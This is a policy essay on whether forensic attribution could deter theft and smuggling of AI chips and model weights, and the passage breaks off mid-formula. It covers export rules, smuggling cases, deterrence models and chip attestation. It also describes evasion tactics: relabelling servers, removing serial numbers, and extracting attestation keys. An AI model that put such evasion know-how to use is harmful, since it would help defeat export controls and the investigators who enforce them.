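# Can forensic attribution deter the theft of AI chips and model weights?

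## What is stolen or diverted, and the proposal to trace it

Forensic attribution uses physical or digital evidence to establish what someone took, what route it travelled and who was responsible. Police laboratories do this with bullets and forged banknotes, and governments do it with nuclear material that turns up on the black market. In December 2022 an American think tank suggested doing it for the trained models behind advanced AI and the chips that carry out the calculations. The hope is that people, companies and perhaps states will be deterred from taking either if they expect investigators to trace the loss back to them.

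Chips and model weights differ a good deal as evidence, because a chip is a manufactured object that can only be in one place at a time, while weights are a file that anyone with read access can copy.

### The chip and its route to a data centre

The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Engineers first made GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. GPUs also suit AI because they do thousands of calculations at once, and training or running an AI model requires an enormous number of simple calculations.

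Nvidia designs the chips, and specialised factories make them. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, described the next steps to a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, in testimony covered by The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Computer makers buy the chips, build them into servers with other companies' parts, and sell the servers to data centres or to cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Resellers and brokers can stand between the server maker and the final user. Chips therefore often cross borders inside whole servers. Some of these servers hold only a handful of chips, yet are as big as a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 such machines into China, though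 Huang used to insist that they were too big to smuggle.

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use the machines, and to allow in-person inspections. Each resale adds another party between the buyer who made that promise and the server's final user.

The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's high-end chips to China since August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, followed with a general rule. Export controls require government permission to send certain goods or technology to certain destinations or users. BIS says it aims to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Officials also want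 to keep American AI companies ahead. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes both aims, under the headings of national security and technological leadership.

That revision, in force since January 2026, also loosened the ban. Officials now decide case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the exports will not make American customers wait longer and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. By December 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 of the less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. An Nvidia chip in a Shanghai data centre therefore proves little unless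 an investigator knows which model it is and whether a licence covered that sale.

A chip's location became an even weaker clue in November 2026. Until then, American enforcement had largely focused on where chips went and paid little attention to who used them, so a company in Shenzhen could rent time on restricted chips in Malaysia. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, the rules' measure of computing speed. That equals about 570 chips at the upper limit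 of what the January revision covers. The rule also applies to changes of use after export, so a violation can now occur without the chip being moved.

The government maintains that such rentals had been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls that reading contestable, and The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks it as retroactive. For rentals before November, an investigator might therefore prove who used which chips without settling whether anyone broke the law.

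### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model's answers are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the model. The largest models' weights fill terabytes of storage.

RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their weights, argues that a thief would want the weights more than anything else the companies own because they embody the data, computing power and research that went into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and the investment behind the most powerful models now runs to billions. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense but still needs enough computing power to run the model, which costs a tiny fraction of training it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the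 arrangement of layers into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief can then run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to the commercial version.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may discover the theft only through a record of unusual network traffic or when the copy appears somewhere else. Customs officers can recover a smuggled server by seizing it, but no one can reverse the theft of weights, because a court that orders a thief to delete a file cannot know how many other copies exist. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024.

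According to a Financial Times report summarised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can withstand conventional attacks but is vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

Export law offers little help against the theft of model weights, which is now covered chiefly by hacking and trade secret laws. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control category for certain model weights. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule containing that category, and it deleted the category in its November 2026 rule.

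### Four acts that go by the name of theft

Stealing a chip is theft in the everyday sense. Someone takes hardware from its owner, who notices it is missing and has good reason to call the police.

Diversion means moving legally sold goods to a buyer, place or use that export rules forbid. The seller has been paid and nobody is missing any goods, so an investigation cannot start from a victim's complaint. People who know the true destination usually have good reason to keep quiet about it. The roughly six American smuggling prosecutions that GZERO Media counts involve diversion.

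Stealing weights means copying the file without permission, either by breaking into a network or by abusing access the thief already has. The developer is a victim with a motive to report the theft, but may not know about it.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. The copier sends the model many questions, as a customer might, and trains another model on the answers. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) stresses that this relies on the normal operation of the model. Lohn says it is uncertain whether American statutes on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage forbid it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company have accused China of using their models' outputs in this way. A bill introduced in the Senate in April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would respond to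 the practice, but Lohn doubts that its enforcement powers are as strong as its title suggests.

As that title suggests, people often group these acts together. RAND does so deliberately, defining its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and listing distillation as a method of attack alongside password cracking and armed break-ins. The grouping makes sense for a company trying to keep its model's abilities to itself, but it works badly for an investigator, because a distilled model has its own weights, different from those of the model it imitates. Showing that two models answer alike therefore doesn't prove that anyone stole a file.

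### Which item, which route, which actor

Attribution has to establish which particular chip or which developer's model has been found, how it got there from its rightful place, and who moved it or paid or ordered someone else to do so. Each of these requires different evidence, and establishing one may not help an investigator establish the others.

GZERO Media reports that research institutes and universities in China acquired restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, most recently in November 2026, and that the purchases are a matter of public record. The purchases break no Chinese law, since local vendors are free to sell such chips once they are in the country. The procurement records show what sort of chip an institute bought but not who took it out of the legal trade, and any number of sales may lie between Nvidia's first customer and the institute's supplier.

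Brokers, who arrange purchases and shipments for someone else, are the most familiar suspects. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas brought a case alleging that a ring removed Nvidia labels from $160 million worth of shipments bound for Hong Kong and China. The Wire China reports that after agents detained one of the ring's shipments in Atlanta, the broker turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Workers there allegedly opened deliveries from the computer maker Lenovo and relabelled the chips with the name of a fake company.

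Insiders can divert chips or steal model weights. The Justice Department has charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, with illegally routing $510 million worth of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have also accused some of the people who inspect servers at customers' sites of working with smugglers. In a separate case, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing over 1,000 confidential files. The indictment, as reported by The Cipher Brief, alleges that Ding uploaded them to a personal cloud account over a year while secretly working for two companies based in China. According to the charge, the files concerned Google's AI infrastructure, not model weights. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk to weights as well.

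An entire firm may be responsible for diverting chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a partner of Nvidia, allegedly acquired servers that ended up with a technology company in Shanghai. American authorities have opened a criminal investigation and put the company on a trade blacklist. Huang has said he does not believe Megaspeed diverted chips. Authorities from the United States and Singapore inspected its premises in 2025 and questioned a former executive, but Singapore could not find enough evidence to charge anyone, even with a good idea of the route the servers took.

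States are the hardest to identify, partly because they can act through any of the others. RAND treats operations by highly resourced states as the most capable attacks on model weights, and among the most secretive. But a Chinese destination is poor evidence that the Chinese government ordered the theft or diversion. Lohn calls China's incentives mixed because its government wants American technology but also promotes domestic chips. As of April 2026, Chinese buyers had not purchased any of the American chips that Washington had newly allowed them to buy. A server may have been smuggled simply because a company wanted better hardware than its own government would like it to buy.

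Several parties can therefore be responsible for one diverted shipment: the person who changed the label, the company that paid, and possibly an official who asked for the goods. If investigators identify only the person who changed the label, the company and any official involved have little to fear.

### The proposal of December 2022

*Could a National AI Forensics Lab Help Address AI Chip Smuggling?* (2022), a short blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, was an early proposal to use forensics against this problem. It came out on December 14, about ten weeks after the general export rule, and offered its plan "in broad strokes". It argued that the new restrictions invited smuggling and did not reach Chinese-owned companies operating outside China. The second complaint was fair, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to chips sent to third countries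 for an entity headquartered in China.

The post took nuclear forensics as its model. That field grew from the work of an informal group of scientists who developed methods for examining nuclear material after thefts from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. The post draws a lesson from this history about the "deterrence value" of investing in forensics. It does not name anyone whom the new science deterred, so its only support for the lesson is the comparison itself.

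The post proposed a national network of AI forensics laboratories within the government's cybersecurity infrastructure. The laboratories would have complementary skills, draw on expertise from several agencies and countries, and analyse incidents involving AI. They might also develop security norms.

The post suggested three topics for early research. The first was remote sensing of data centres to detect signs of a large training run. The second was fingerprinting inference chips, which run finished models, "from random sampling", presumably of the chips' outputs. The third was fingerprinting models from the answers they give through the interface customers use.

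The post refers to smuggling in its title and theft in its text, but does not distinguish between them. Its research list is also weighted toward identifying and locating chips and models. Chip and model fingerprints can help an investigator identify an item, and remote sensing can show that a large cluster of chips is operating in a certain place, but none of the three would reveal how the chips got there or who copied the model. The post's only suggestion for answering those questions is that law enforcement agencies advise on procedures for collecting evidence.

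## When the prospect of being traced deters

The Foundation for American Innovation proposed its laboratories partly to deter theft, but did not explain how tracing one theft would discourage the next. Deterrence theory offers an explanation and also identifies cases where tracing makes no difference.

Deterrence takes two forms. Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to succeed, for example by guarding model weights so well that hackers give up. Deterrence by punishment makes a penalty likely enough and large enough to put people off. Attribution mostly serves deterrence by punishment, since authorities need to identify the offender before they can punish them.

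### The expected penalty

Suppose a thief would gain G from a theft. Let p be the chance that investigators identify the thief, q the chance that punishment follows once they have, and F the thief's loss if it does. The expected penalty is then p × q × F. A thief who cares only about the average outcome will hold back if

G < p × q × F

In a hypothetical case, a broker would make $10 million by diverting a shipment of chips and lose $50 million if punished, counting the fine, the ruined business and any prison time.

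| Invented case | p | q | Expected penalty | Does it exceed the $10m gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tracing | 0.3 | 0.5 | $7.5m | No |
| Better tracing | 0.5 | 0.5 | $12.5m | Yes |
| Perfect tracing, but a state protects the broker | 1 | 0.05 | $2.5m | No |

With q at 0.5, the broker is deterred once p passes 0.4. Real brokers have different gains and losses, so each improvement in tracing would probably deter a few more of them, and there is no single threshold laboratories must reach. But forensics can do very little to deter the protected broker. With q at 0.05, F would have to exceed $200 million to deter this broker, even if investigators identified the culprit every time.

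Under the formula, the thief also keeps the gain even when punished. If the authorities seize the servers when they punish the broker, the broker loses that $10 million too, which effectively raises F to $60 million. But a thief who copies model weights may still have the model after being punished.

### Punishing the innocent

The example so far assumes that an honest broker is never punished. Suppose instead that the broker works in a port with a bad reputation and has a 10 percent chance of being punished even without smuggling. With better tracing, a guilty broker's chance is 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). Smuggling therefore adds only 15 percentage points of risk, or $7.5 million in expected penalties, and the $10 million shipment is worth the gamble again. If the authorities blamed this broker regardless of the evidence, smuggling would add no risk for the broker, and other smugglers would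 have even less to worry about.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this for cyberattacks. One of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike a defender. The defender sees evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. If punishing the guilty party has a benefit of y and punishing an innocent one has a cost of 1, the defender punishes a suspect only when the chance that the suspect is innocent is below y.

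An attacker strikes when its gain exceeds a cutoff x*, given by

x* = Σ (aₛ − bₛ) × rₛ

Here aₛ is the chance that evidence s appears if the attacker strikes, bₛ is the chance that it appears if nobody strikes, and rₛ is the chance that the defender punishes this attacker after seeing it. The sum runs over every kind of evidence, and the attacker's loss from punishment is set to 1. Evidence that is equally likely with and without an attack adds nothing to the sum, however likely the defender is to punish after seeing it. In the port example, the broker smuggles because the gain, 0.2 of the possible loss, exceeds x*, which is 0.15.

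Baliga and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error:

- A false alarm is evidence of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like Russian hackers going after its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired them to simulate an attack.
- A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses. Iran put the breakdown of its nuclear centrifuges down to bad parts, incompetence or sabotage by its own people, while the Stuxnet computer worm was wrecking them.
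- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Defense Department attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Because the defender can misidentify its attacker, each attacker's behavior affects the others. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender has more reason to suspect it after any attack and less reason to suspect the rest, who then face less punishment and attack more. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence exploited this when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, the attackers most worth imitating are the aggressive ones and those whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to them is more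 convincing.

Likewise, a government that assumed Beijing was behind every stolen model would make it easier for criminal gangs and rival developers to steal models without being blamed.

### When better evidence does not help

Baliga and colleagues prove that several kinds of better evidence always strengthen deterrence, or at least never weaken it. Reducing false alarms is one. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender always identifies the newly detected culprits correctly, or if the improvement doesn't affect how well the defender tells culprits apart. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough confidence to punish the culprit, because such unsolved cases make the evidence against everyone else less clear.

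Two other improvements can backfire. The first is detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify. In the paper's worked example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are potential attackers. Iran punishes a country only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the country is guilty. Before detection improves, Iran misses a third of all attacks. The rest of Israel's attacks leave a trace that points to Israel. A third of Saudi attacks leave the same trace, and another third leave one that is unmistakably Saudi. In equilibrium (where nobody can do better by changing course alone), Israel takes four in five of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half.

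Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. A Saudi-looking trace is no longer strong enough evidence to punish anyone, so Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. More of the Israeli-looking traces now come from Saudi attacks, so Iran's confidence in those also drops below 75 percent, and it stops punishing Israel. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

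A provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model derives from another, could have a similar effect. If the test exposed more stolen models but didn't help identify the thieves, and the new cases resembled another suspect's work, investigators could become less sure of each suspect's guilt.

Better attribution can backfire in a second way, by refining evidence that was already good enough to act on. Suppose the United States punishes some attacks that come from North Korean servers, knowing that a few may be false alarms. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. Finding the snippet makes North Korea's guilt certain, but an attack without it now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to punish it. In the paper's example, the chance of punishment when the snippet is missing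 falls from two thirds to one third, and the chance that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third. Similarly, a developer that could sometimes find a watermark (a mark deliberately put into a model to identify it later) might become less willing to act against suspicious models in which it found none.

These results are based on chosen numbers and show only that better chip tracing could backfire. An assessment of a new method therefore has to consider how it affects the cases it leaves unsolved.

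Part of the remedy is to commit to a policy in advance. Once an attack has happened, the defender weighs only the costs and benefits of punishing it, and ignores the attacks that a reputation for punishing would have prevented. In the model, a defender that can commit beforehand faces fewer attacks. Commitment can also make punishment less likely in some cases. In one example, it raises the chance of punishment after strong evidence from a half to three quarters and lowers it after ambiguous evidence from a half to zero. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends this combination to the US government.

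Baliga and colleagues argue that a defender should threaten the adversaries most likely to change their behaviour in response, who may not be the most aggressive. An adversary might respond because its attacks are easy to attribute or because extra punishment would hurt it most. By that reasoning, a distributor with a reputation and assets in the United States may be a better target for a threat than an intelligence agency, even if the agency does more harm.

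### When the culprit has nothing to fear

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who is sure of the culprit wants to punish it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its "blame game", an attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame. An invulnerable attacker keeps its whole gain whatever the victim does, perhaps because the victim has no suitable response. The victim must choose whether to blame the attacker or stay quiet, and may or may not know which type it faces.

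An invulnerable attacker always attacks, so the victim's knowledge makes no difference. A vulnerable attacker compares its gain, G, with its loss from being blamed, l. If the victim seems ready to blame, the attacker strikes only when G is larger than l. If the victim seems unsure, the attacker holds back only when it thinks the probability that the victim actually knows is greater than G/l. With the broker's invented figures of $10 million for G and $50 million for l, a probability just over 20 percent would be enough to deter the attack.

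A victim may also have good reason not to name a culprit it has identified. Accusing an attacker and then failing to act makes the victim look weak, so a victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable stays silent if a futile accusation would hurt it more than inaction. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for bombing its unfinished nuclear facility, and why Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to pressure it. Public anger can lead a victim to make the accusation anyway by making silence more damaging, as they argue it did when Washington blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic Party in 2016.

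A victim who is unsure should accuse the attacker if the chance v that the attacker is vulnerable satisfies

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

C is the victim's loss from accusing an invulnerable attacker on weak evidence, n is its loss from staying silent, and g is its gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker. If C were 6, n were 1 and g were 4 (these values are also invented), the victim would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the attacker is vulnerable.

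Edwards and colleagues also claim that a victim rarely benefits from improving its ability to attribute attacks, and that only reducing the attacker's gain or raising its loss works. This is convincing for invulnerable attackers but hard to reconcile with their own G/l result for vulnerable ones, since a victim known to have better forensics would give them more reason to worry. They also accept that peace could be more stable if both sides improved their attribution. The safer conclusion is that better forensics can deter attackers who have something to lose, and that for others the money would be better spent on preventing theft.

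### Certainty against severity

A large penalty, F, can make up for a small probability of capture, p, if the thief cares only about the average outcome, because doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. Durlauf and Nagin use this equivalence to compare sanctions, varying the probability of capture and the length of the sentence while holding their product constant. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that the equivalence fails for people who enjoy risk. They respond more to a given percentage increase in the chance of getting caught than to the same percentage increase in the penalty.

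Studies of ordinary crime also suggest that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin reviews five studies of the threat of prison that he finds convincing. In three, harsher sentences had no detectable effect. One of these looked at extra prison time for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and the other two looked at the tougher treatment offenders face on reaching adulthood. In the fourth, California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with 25 years or more for a third serious offence, lowered arrest rates by about 20 percent among those with two strikes. The fifth was a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, and it found that an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay.

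Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment. He specifies apprehension rather than punishment because almost all the evidence concerns the probability that the police catch the offender, which corresponds roughly to p in the formula. Punishment also depends on q, the probability that a caught offender is then charged, convicted and sentenced, and there is little evidence about the deterrent effect of q.

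Catching people may matter so much partly because someone who is arrested can lose a job, friends and standing before any court has acted. A legitimate server company might similarly lose customers and suppliers as soon as investigators named it, though a front company set up for one shipment wouldn't. Another reason is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. And adding years to an already long sentence may not make it much more frightening.

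Deterrence still requires some severity. The people who paid their fines did so because jail was unpleasant, and a $100,000 penalty would not deter a broker making $10 million, even if it were certain.

It is less clear that the finding applies to chips and weights, because much of the evidence concerns police who are visible before a crime. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime places in Minneapolis reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Diversion is more like fraud than robbery, since it relies on false paperwork and false customers. Nagin also thinks that better investigation after a crime probably does little to raise the risk of capture. Forensic laboratories work after the crime, so his review supports inspecting warehouses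 more than building laboratories.

The best evidence that forensic laboratories can deter crime comes from DNA databases. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø studied a 2005 reform in Denmark that let police add almost anyone charged with a serious offence to a national database. The share of charged people whose DNA went on file rose from 4 percent to almost 40 percent within months. By comparing people charged before and after the reform, the researchers estimated that registration cut the share with a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points from a baseline of 15.3 percent, a drop of 42 percent.

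A database can also raise convictions by catching people who would otherwise have got away. To separate this effect from deterrence, the researchers looked at charges that police filed too soon after the crime for a DNA match to have played a part. They estimate that a 1 percent increase in the chance of detection reduces crime by 2.7 percent over three years. Popular Science's *DNA databases may deter criminals, but at what cost?* describes an earlier American study by Doleac, in which violent offenders who had given a DNA sample were 17 percent less likely to reoffend within five years of release, and serious property offenders 6 percent less likely.

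Traceability can therefore deter crime, though the Danish effect faded somewhat. After three years, the share of registered people with any new conviction was only 4.7 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 37.5 percent, and that estimate is less certain. More important for AI, the Danish police already had the offender's name and DNA sample on file, so a match identified a person they could arrest. A serial number on a seized chip identifies only the chip, so it would be a mistake to use the 2.7 figure to forecast smuggling.

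### What the thief believes, and how soon punishment comes

Deterrence depends on what thieves believe p to be. If investigators could trace every stolen model but nobody knew it, they would catch thieves without deterring any until word got around. An undeserved reputation for tracing every theft could deter people for a while. Tyler (2024), a review of research on perceived risk, reports that studies typically find a significant effect of perceived certainty on behaviour. However, changing people's perceptions is not always enough. In one study that Nagin reviews, young men put their risk of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but there was no convincing sign that they committed less crime.

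Tyler ranks the speed of punishment as less important than its likelihood but more important than its severity. The evidence on speed is weaker than that ranking suggests. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, surveyed economists and criminologists who study crime. Nearly half thought that speed plays a major role in deterrence, but 35 percent knew of no evidence and another 22 percent called the evidence scarce.

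Dušek and Traxler then tested the idea with speed cameras in a Czech town. Some tickets went out within days and others after weeks or months, partly because of a backlog and partly because the researchers randomised the order of processing. Drivers who received a ticket became 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed, and the delay had no detectable effect on this. A long delay made them 7 to 9 percent less likely to pay on time, perhaps because they inferred that the authority was not very good at chasing people. In a laboratory experiment, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues found that immediate punishment and the longest delay both deterred better than delays in between.

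Delay still matters for at least two reasons. First, offenders may carry on until they hear from the authorities, so a fast ticket slows a driver down sooner, and an early arrest could prevent a broker's next ten shipments. Second, a business gives less weight to a loss the further away it is. If the hypothetical broker discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a $50 million loss five years away is worth about $31 million today. With p and q both at 0.5, the expected penalty drops from $12.5 million to about $7.8 million, and the shipment is profitable again. Delay may not weaken the threat of prison in the same way, since some people would rather serve a sentence sooner than later.

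### Whether to publicise the method

Announcing a tracing method raises thieves' estimate of p, but it may also help them avoid being traced. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a secret method identifies 60 percent of thieves, but thieves believe it identifies only 10 percent. With q at 0.5 and F at $50 million, they expect a penalty of $2.5 million and steal. If investigators announce the method and thieves' precautions lower its success rate to 50 percent, thieves who believe that figure expect a penalty of $12.5 million and stop. If precautions lower the rate to 30 percent, the expected penalty is only $7.5 million, so thieves keep stealing and investigators identify half as many of them as before.

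Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, and both of their examples of backfiring depend on this assumption. They note that an improvement the attackers didn't know about could only help the defender. This supports keeping some methods secret, although complete secrecy gives up the deterrent effect. The Danish reform was a public law, and offenders could have responded by being more careful about leaving DNA. But total reported crime also fell by around 5 percent, which suggests that at least some of them stopped offending.

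It may be possible to advertise a capability while keeping the details secret, but thieves have reason to doubt such claims. As Edwards and colleagues point out, governments have an incentive to overstate how well they can attribute attacks. Outsiders also doubt attributions based on secret methods. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, experts were sceptical until the FBI released more evidence. Convincing a court or an ally could therefore mean revealing something that future thieves can use. A method that still works when everyone understands it, as DNA matching largely does, avoids most of this problem.

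### Conditions for credible attribution

An attribution that is going to deter the next thief has to meet roughly five conditions:

1. Accuracy. Investigators must find a good share of the guilty and seldom accuse the innocent, because the deterrent is the gap between the two risks.
2. Speed. The finding should come early enough to interrupt a series of thefts, and before the penalty is so distant that the thief can discount it.
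3. Evidence that can be shown. Prosecutors, allies or the public must be able to examine enough of it to support a penalty, and would-be thieves must have reason to believe that the method works.
4. A reachable culprit. The person, company or state identified must have something that the authorities can take away, such as liberty, assets or access to a market.
5. Willingness to punish. The authorities must be prepared to bear the cost of acting, and would-be thieves must expect them to.

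Accuracy determines most of p. Reach and willingness determine most of q and F, while evidence that can be shown affects both q and thieves' own estimate of p. Because the formula multiplies these terms, a high value for one cannot make up for another that is close to zero. For example, an investigator with excellent evidence could trace a stolen model to a named officer in a foreign intelligence service without deterring that officer's colleagues.

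## How a chip can be identified and located

An investigator who finds a suspicious server must first identify the chips inside it, because sales records help only once they can be matched to a particular item. AI servers carry printed labels, serial numbers stored in their electronics, and secret keys built into the chips. These identifiers differ in how hard they are to fake and in who keeps the matching record.

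### Labels, serial numbers and keys

A printed label is the easiest identifier to read because a customs officer doesn't have to switch the machine on. The server maker and its distributors have records that link the number on the label to an order. But labels can be removed or moved to another machine. In the Super Micro case, GZERO Media reports, smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. A missing label leaves investigators with an unidentified machine, but a label from another machine is worse because the false match may lead them to an honest customer's purchase.

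The circuit board that carries the chip also stores a serial number in its firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Nvidia's standard tools display this number when the machine is running, and it should match the one on the board's label. If it doesn't, someone may have tampered with the label. A stored number is harder to remove than a sticker, but altered software can report any number in its place. Technicians also replace faulty boards, so a server's own serial number doesn't establish which chips it now holds.

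Attestation is a stronger check. It is a signed message by which a chip proves its identity and state, using a secret key built into it. The exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The checker sends the chip a new random number, so that nobody can pass off a recording of an old reply.
2. The chip measures its firmware and settings, adds the random number and signs the result with its secret key.
3. The checker uses a certificate, a signed record that traces back to Nvidia, to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
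4. The checker compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware.

The chip's signing key is supposed never to leave it, so copying a sticker or serial number is not enough to impersonate the chip. The dummy servers that allegedly fooled American inspectors in the Super Micro case could not have signed anything. A successful attestation proves that a genuine chip with a particular key was switched on and replied, and that its firmware matched Nvidia's reference, but not where the chip was or who was using it. If someone extracted the key, a different device could pass the same test, so if a key turns up in two places at once, its attestations should count as compromised evidence.

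Even a perfect identification needs a reference library, a collection of known samples or records that investigators compare with an unknown item. Nvidia can link a serial number or key to the computer maker that bought the chip. The computer maker should know which server the chip went into and who bought that server. After that, the only records may belong to resellers, who may themselves be suspects. Huang told senators that Nvidia makes its direct customers follow export controls but has very little visibility further down the chain, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out at the same hearing that he used to claim Nvidia tracked every chip, Business Today also reported. The earlier claim could be true of the first sale, which investigators are least likely to need help tracing.

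### What taking a chip apart adds

If a chip won't switch on, or its seller may have lied about where it came from, a laboratory can take it apart. The laboratory opens the package, photographs the die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) and cuts through it to examine the transistors under an electron microscope. Factories differ in the dimensions, materials and layout of the structures they make, so a specialist with enough samples of known origin can identify the factory and the generation of its manufacturing process.

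A teardown normally can't distinguish one copy of a chip from another, because the factory prints the same pattern on every die. It also destroys the sample. A laboratory that expects its findings to be used in court should therefore record the labels and run any electronic checks before the teardown, and keep an untouched chip from the same batch for the defence to examine.

The best-known teardown in this field took place in 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that specialises in teardowns, opened an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei. It found a die made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips that other companies design. Since September 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. TechInsights told TSMC, which alerted the US Commerce Department in October 2024.

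The die showed which factory had made it, but not how Huawei got it. TSMC might have knowingly broken the rules, Huawei might have been using old stock, or another customer might have ordered the chips on Huawei's behalf. TSMC's order records could help narrow down these explanations. Each design needs its own set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuits, so a manufacturer can tell which customer ordered a given pattern. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the die matched chips ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo.

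All three companies denied wrongdoing. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, and Huawei said it had not had chips made at TSMC since that year's rules took effect. Both statements could be literally true if somebody else placed the orders. Sophgo said it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and that it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with a matching die, but the match doesn't show who passed the chips on or what Sophgo's managers knew. Investigators would need shipping records, payment records or messages to establish those facts.

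Without waiting for a public answer, the American government ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence, usually refused, to receive controlled US goods. A rule from the same month required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless an approved designer or packaging company gives them grounds to think otherwise. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

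By then many chips had already reached Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Huawei's alleged purchases through front companies at more than 2 million TSMC chips. In October 2025 TechInsights also found TSMC dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, which is consistent with Huawei still using up its stock. The teardown exposed a supply route and helped to close it, but came too late to keep those chips from Huawei. It may do more to deter future front companies, which now know that a single die can be traced to their orders.

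### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

None of these methods shows where a working chip is now. GPS is unreliable for this because its signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to reply to a message.

The checker sets up "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go there and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres therefore satisfies

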